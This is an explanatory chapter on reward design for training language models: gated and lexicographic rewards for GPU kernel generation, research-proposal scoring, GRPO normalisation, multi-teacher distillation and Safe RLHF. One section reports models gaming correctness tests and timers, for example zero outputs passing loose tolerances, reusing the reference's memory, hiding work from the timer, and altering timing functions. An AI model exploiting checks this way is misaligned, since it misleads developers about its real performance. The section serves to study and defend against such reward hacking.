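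The right slack, like the right penalty weight, depends on the scale of the reward. A slack set as a percentage of the value adjusts to that scale, but it also depends on where the reward's zero point is set. In a task that never ends, adding 1 point to the safety reward at every step doesn't change which policies are better. But with a discount factor of 0.99, it adds 100 points to every value, so a 5% slack grows by 5 points.

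A percentage slack also nearly disappears when the safest action has an expected cost close to zero. This might explain why the value-based agent on the grid earned nothing. Its slack was 5% of the best value, so if that value was close to zero, tiny differences in estimated risk could have decided every move. Projection without a tilt avoids the scaling problem, because multiplying a safety reward by 10 lengthens its gradient without changing which directions oppose it.

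The second reward has no effect when only one option is best under the first. If the robot's safety reward increases with its distance from the stairs, one position in the corridor is best, and speed doesn't matter. A safety reward that is the same at every distance beyond one metre would let the robot choose the fastest path within the safe area, but the designer would have to decide that one metre is safe enough.

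## Language models rewarded for correctness before quality

Putting one criterion first is easiest when each episode earns a single reward at its end. Developers often train language models this way, with the model writing a complete answer, a program checking it, and the model receiving one number. Because there are no rewards along the way, they cannot outweigh the final one or give the model a reason to stop early or keep going.

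A gated reward gives nothing for an incorrect answer and a fixed amount plus a quality bonus for a correct one. If the bonus is never negative, every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The fixed amount can be much smaller than the offset in the routing problem, because an incorrect answer gets no quality bonus.

### Gated rewards for fast code

Several groups have used gated rewards to train models to write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Each task in KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, gives the model a reference program written in PyTorch, a neural network library. The model has to write a faster kernel that produces the same output.

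Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, give an incorrect kernel 0 and a correct one

0.3 + speedup,

where the speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the kernel's. A correct kernel that takes twice as long as the reference earns 0.8, and one that takes half as long earns 2.3.

Later designs limit the speed bonus. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct kernel 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) uses an S-shaped curve that keeps the reward below 1. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed steps: −1 for an incorrect kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 if it also takes over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 if it beats PyTorch's compiler by the same margin. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 for code that compiles, another 1.0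 if it is correct, and up to 1.5 for speed.

| Design | Incorrect | Correct, as fast as the baseline | Correct, twice as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | 0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | None |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tehrani and colleagues | 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Dai and colleagues | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| *AMDKernelVault* | 0 or 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.78 | 2.9 |

All five rewards rank any correct kernel above any incorrect one. They do not rank policies by their probability of being correct, because the probability-gap condition from planning applies here. Suppose a correct kernel earns a fixed amount plus its speedup, and an incorrect one earns 0. A model can write a safe kernel with a speedup of 1, or attempt a rewrite with a speedup of 3 that is correct 40% of the time. If the fixed amount is 0.3, the safe kernel earns 1.3 and the rewrite averages 1.32, so attempting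 the rewrite is slightly better. If the fixed amount is 1, the safe kernel is better, earning 2 against an average of 1.6.

Baronio and colleagues tried fixed amounts of 0 and 1 as well as 0.3. With 1, the model concentrated on correctness and explored speed less, and its reward levelled off and then fell. With 0, the reward also levelled off. They chose 0.3, but when the model had only one attempt per task, its reward levelled off with that amount too, after about 50 training steps. These runs are weak evidence that 0.3 is the right amount.

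Training improved once the model could revise each kernel over four rounds. The reward for each round was its own score plus the scores of later rounds, discounted by a factor of 0.4 per round. If an incorrect draft leads to a correct kernel as fast as the reference and then to one twice as fast, the draft receives 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.16 × 2.3 = 0.89, more than the 0.8 for a correct final kernel that runs at half speed. This deliberately relaxes the correctness requirement for drafts so the model can learn from useful mistakes. On 100 new tasks, with 16 attempts of eight rounds each, the models trained on one round and on four both found a correct kernel for 82% of tasks, compared with 56% before training. The average speedup of the best kernels was 0.85 for the model trained on one round and 1.10 for the one trained on four.

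Tehrani and colleagues obtained a much larger gain in correctness than in speed. Training raised the share of problems that GPT-5 solved correctly on the first attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%, while the average speedup over PyTorch's compiler rose only from 0.73 to 0.81. Their reward makes this result likely, because it rises by 0.55 when an incorrect kernel becomes a correct one of ordinary speed and by another 0.22 when that kernel's speed doubles. They also note that the trained model solved harder problems, which lowered its average speed.

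A raw speedup can be a poor reward because a large speedup may mean only that the task was easy. Dai and colleagues compared their fixed reward steps with a reward equal to the speedup for correct kernels and −1 for incorrect ones. Correctness was similar, at 98.8% of tasks with the steps and 96.8% with the raw speedup. But the model trained with the steps beat the compiler on 96.8% of tasks, compared with 60.4% for the model trained on the raw speedup.

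Models can also earn the fixed reward for correctness while optimising little of the program, which Liu and colleagues call lazy optimisation. In one example, the model rewrote a simple summation that took 0.014% of the running time and left the rest to PyTorch. Under their reward, a correct program with no real speedup still earns 2 of a possible 4 points. They added a bonus for the share of running time spent in the model's own kernels, and usually discarded training examples where that share was small. The proportion of kernels that were at least 20% faster than the reference then rose substantially.

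As in the routing problem, a correct ranking doesn't ensure that the model will find good answers. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) gives 0 for code that doesn't compile, 0.1 for code that compiles but fails the tests, and 0.5 to 4.0 for correct code. When the model wrote source code under this reward, its best edit was about five times slower than the baseline.

### When the correctness test can be fooled

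Any program that passes the test qualifies for the speed bonus, so a program that passes without doing the work earns the fixed amount plus a bonus for the time it saved.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found such a weakness in KernelBench. At the numerical precision they used, its test accepts an error of 0.01 in each output number. One task asks for a softmax, which turns a row of numbers into proportions that sum to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so a typical correct proportion is about 0.0000025, and an output of all zeros passes. All-zero outputs passed on 4 of the 60 problems they examined.

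Two of the kernels in their results exploited this tolerance. One wrote only 0.3% of its output and had a measured speedup of 283. The other applied the softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row summed to 384 rather than 1. Its speedup of 1.74 looked plausible, and Agarwal and colleagues treated it as their best result for two days. Both exploits appeared even though the models were not being trained on these scores.

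In training, such a kernel could earn far more reward than a correct one. Under the formula in *Kevin*, it would earn 283.3 points for a speedup of 283, while a correct kernel twice as fast as the reference would earn 2.3. With the cap in *Dr. Kernel*, the scores would be 4 and 3, so the incorrect kernel would still score higher, but by much less. Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring errors relative to the size of the correct output, which would reject both incorrect kernels.

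Baronio and colleagues found another flaw in KernelBench. It ran the reference program first, so the tested kernel could reuse the memory that still held the reference's answer. A kernel that computed only part of the output could therefore pass. They fixed this by running the tested kernel first.

Other exploits leave the output correct but falsify the running time. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with speedup as the reward and found that 82 of its 250 programs moved work to a part of the processor that the timer didn't monitor, which made the overall speedup appear to be 18-fold. A correctness gate can't prevent this, because the programs are correct. Correctness still takes priority over quality, but the quality reward is calculated from a false running time.

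*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions by AI agents, or 14.5% of the total, as exploits. The most common exploit, used in 259 of them, was to calculate at a lower precision than the task required and convert the result back. Another 134 altered functions such as the one that reported the running time.

Developers respond by adding conditions to the gate. Liu and colleagues count a program as incorrect if it never runs a kernel of its own. Without this check, training stalled after about 50 steps. Baronio and colleagues give 0 to any program that contains the keywords "try" or "except", because the model had used them to fall back on PyTorch when its own kernel failed. This rule is easy to enforce, but it also rejects programs that use those keywords for legitimate reasons. Such checks can also miss new exploits. KernelBench's cheating detector looks for calls to existing libraries,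 and the two softmax kernels made none.

### EvoIdeator's reversed priorities

A program can check whether code produces the correct output, but a person or another model has to judge a research proposal. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small language model to write research proposals, using a reward that it calls lexicographic. A second model scores each proposal 0 or 1 on each of nine criteria. Five are primary: grounding in existing research, feasibility, a clear problem, attention to risk, and a sound method. The secondary criteria are layout, writing, innovation and length.

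The reward depends on how many primary criteria the proposal meets:

- If it meets at least four, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets.
- If it meets fewer than four, the reward is the number of all nine criteria it meets.

A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7, while one that meets all nine criteria earns 5, which reverses the intended order.

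| Primary criteria met | Lowest reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

A model that maximised this reward would meet exactly three primary criteria and fail the other two. The secondary criteria also never break ties between proposals that meet four or five primary criteria, whereas in a lexicographic order they would. Multiplying the number of primary criteria met by 5 and adding the number of secondary criteria met would fix both problems. Meeting four primary criteria would then earn at least 20, and meeting three would earn at most 19.

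The trained model nevertheless improved on the primary criteria. In the experiments, each model wrote a proposal and revised it once after written feedback from a judge. The table shows the average share of criteria met on 96 test questions, and the primary column is the sum of the five primary scores.

| Model | Primary criteria (of 5) | Writing | Innovation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, first draft | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
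| After training, first draft | 1.45 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Before training, revised | 2.68 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| After training, revised | 3.17 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, revised | 3.37 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The low scores probably explain why the reversal did so little harm. First drafts met fewer than two primary criteria on average, so their reward was nearly always the plain sum of all nine criteria. In that range, meeting another primary criterion always adds a point. The reversal would matter more for a stronger model that often met four or five primary criteria.

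*EvoIdeator* attributes its model's poor compliance with the length limits to the priority given to scientific rigour. That is possible, since meeting the limits earns nothing once a proposal meets four primary criteria. But the main experiments don't include a model trained on the plain sum, so they can't show what the two-part rule contributed. The paper emphasises that its model beat the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 on three of the five primary criteria, although DeepSeek-V3.2 had the higher total. DeepSeek-V3.2 also assigned these scores and may have favoured its own proposals.

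### How group-relative training changes an offset

In Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, the size of a reward matters less than how it compares with other rewards for the same task. The model writes a group of answers to each task. The program then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

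| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1.05, 1.1 | −1.73, 0.47, 0.58, 0.69 |
| 0, 1000, 1000.05, 1000.1 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| 1, 1.05, 1.1, 1.15 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.4 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

Correctness dominates in the first group, where the incorrect answer has a strongly negative advantage and the advantages of the three correct answers differ by at most 0.22. Raising the fixed amount from 1 to 1,000 barely changes the incorrect answer's advantage, but it almost eliminates the differences due to quality among the correct answers. A larger fixed amount therefore does little to strengthen the priority of correctness and can erase the signal for quality.

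When every answer is correct, the offset cancels and the training signal depends only on quality. The difference between rewards of 1 and 1.1 then counts about eight times as much as it did in the first group. The answer that earns 1 has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely even though it is correct.

A gated reward provides no signal when every answer is incorrect. Tehrani and colleagues therefore argue that the model must already be able to solve some of the tasks. When they tried smaller models, the reward quickly levelled off.

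Partial credit restores a training signal, but normalisation exaggerates it. In the last row, one incorrect program earns 0.4 because it compiles. Its advantage is 1.73, the same as a correct program would get if the other three earned nothing. This may be why Baronio and colleagues found that rewarding compilation produced kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct.

Normalisation amplifies exploits in the same way. If one of 16 answers earns a reward by copying the reference program and the rest earn nothing, the copy's advantage is about 3.9, however small the reward. Baronio and colleagues saw smaller models learn exploits like this and switched to a stronger model that could find legitimate solutions. Li and colleagues limit normalised rewards to between −1.5 and 1.5, which weakens the effect of a lone exploit and a rare genuine success equally. They chose 1.5 because they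 consider a speedup of 1.5 significant, but after normalisation the limit is measured in standard deviations and doesn't correspond to any particular speedup.

*EvoIdeator* and *Dr. Kernel* subtract an average from each reward without dividing by the spread, so a difference of 0.1 in quality has the same weight in every group. A larger offset also strengthens the signal for correctness in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. The offset still cancels when every answer is correct, and a group whose rewards are all zero provides no training signal.

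### Sending each answer to the right teacher

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, avoid combining the rewards into one number. They first train several copies of a model, each specialising in one or more objectives, and then use them as teachers for a single student. The student learns by distillation, which means it is trained to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word).

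For each task, the student writes a group of answers. The program checks each answer against the objectives in order of priority and sends it to the teacher for the first objective it fails. With correctness first, reasoning quality second and conciseness third, the results might be as follows.

| Student's answer | Teacher |
|---|---|
| Short but incorrect | Correctness |
| Correct but poorly reasoned | Reasoning quality |
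| Correct and well reasoned but too long | Conciseness |
| Passes every check | None |

An incorrect answer always goes to the correctness teacher, even if every answer in the group is incorrect. The teacher's probabilities then give the student guidance on every token, whereas a gated reward would give none. For objectives measured on a continuous scale, an answer fails if it scores below the group's average.

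A lower-priority teacher might still push the student towards worse reasoning, so the program removes the part of that teacher's correction that opposes the higher-priority teachers. This resembles gradient projection, but it works on token probabilities instead of the model's parameters. Jang and colleagues describe it as a local rule that does not guarantee a lexicographically optimal policy.

They tested the method on three sets of competition mathematics problems, using a model with about 30 billion parameters. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement each method kept, with the original model at 0% and the best specialist for each objective at 100%. Here one teacher covered both correctness and reasoning quality, and another covered conciseness.

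| Method | Correctness | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic distillation | 103% | 103% | 47% |
| Gated reward | 70% | 40% | 49% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | −458% | −154% | 356% |
| Weighted sum, correctness × 25 | −32% | −2% | 91% |
| Reasoning specialist alone | 100% | 100% | 39% |

The weighted sum comes from GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. With equal weights, the lower-priority reward for short answers overwhelmed the reward for correctness. The model's average answer shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and its accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. With 25 times as much weight on correctness, accuracy recovered to 70.0%.

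The evidence against the gated reward is weaker. Its accuracy was about 73.4%, compared with 74.5% for lexicographic distillation, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. The distilled student also closely resembles the reasoning specialist, which was already more concise than the original model. The program had to protect a higher-priority teacher's guidance on only 0.6% of answers. These should include every answer sent to the conciseness teacher, so that teacher probably had very little influence.

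A second experiment used four teachers and split reasoning quality into correct reasoning, verification and efficiency. The student kept 91% of the gain in correct answers and 89% of the gain in correct reasoning. Other combined methods kept at most 57% and 64%. Without the projection step, the student kept 54% and 70%. With randomly assigned teachers, its accuracy fell below the original model's.

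The student scored slightly below the original model on verification and efficiency, but kept 28% of the gain in conciseness. The specialist in correct reasoning did better than the student on both top priorities and averaged higher across all five objectives (42% against 40%). The student was better only on efficiency and conciseness. A strict priority order would therefore favour deploying that specialist alone. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that strict routing can leave lower-priority teachers with too few answers to correct.

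### Helpfulness and harmlessness

There is rarely a test that settles whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new answers. If people judge only which answer is better overall, they have to decide for themselves how much helpfulness makes up for harm.

Safe RLHF, published by Dai, Pan and colleagues in 2023, uses separate human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model from the harmlessness comparisons. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, and adjusts the penalty weight with the same kind of multiplier update as in Safety Gym. The developers also tried fixed weights, and found that very low or very high ones sacrificed one goal for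 the other.

This method subtracts a penalty from a harmful answer's helpfulness score, whereas a gate would remove the score entirely. A harmful answer can therefore outscore a harmless refusal if it is helpful enough. The limit also applies only to the average across answers, so very cautious answers can offset a harmful one, just as safe trips could offset an unsafe one for the parcel robot.

Peng, Guo and colleagues call this problem safety compensation in their 2024 work on Rectified Policy Optimization. Their method penalises violations on each prompt separately, so excessive caution on one question can't offset a harmful answer to another. This is closer to putting harmlessness first, but it still relies on a learned cost model, so a harmful answer that the model scores as harmless incurs no penalty, just as an output of zeros could pass KernelBench's test.
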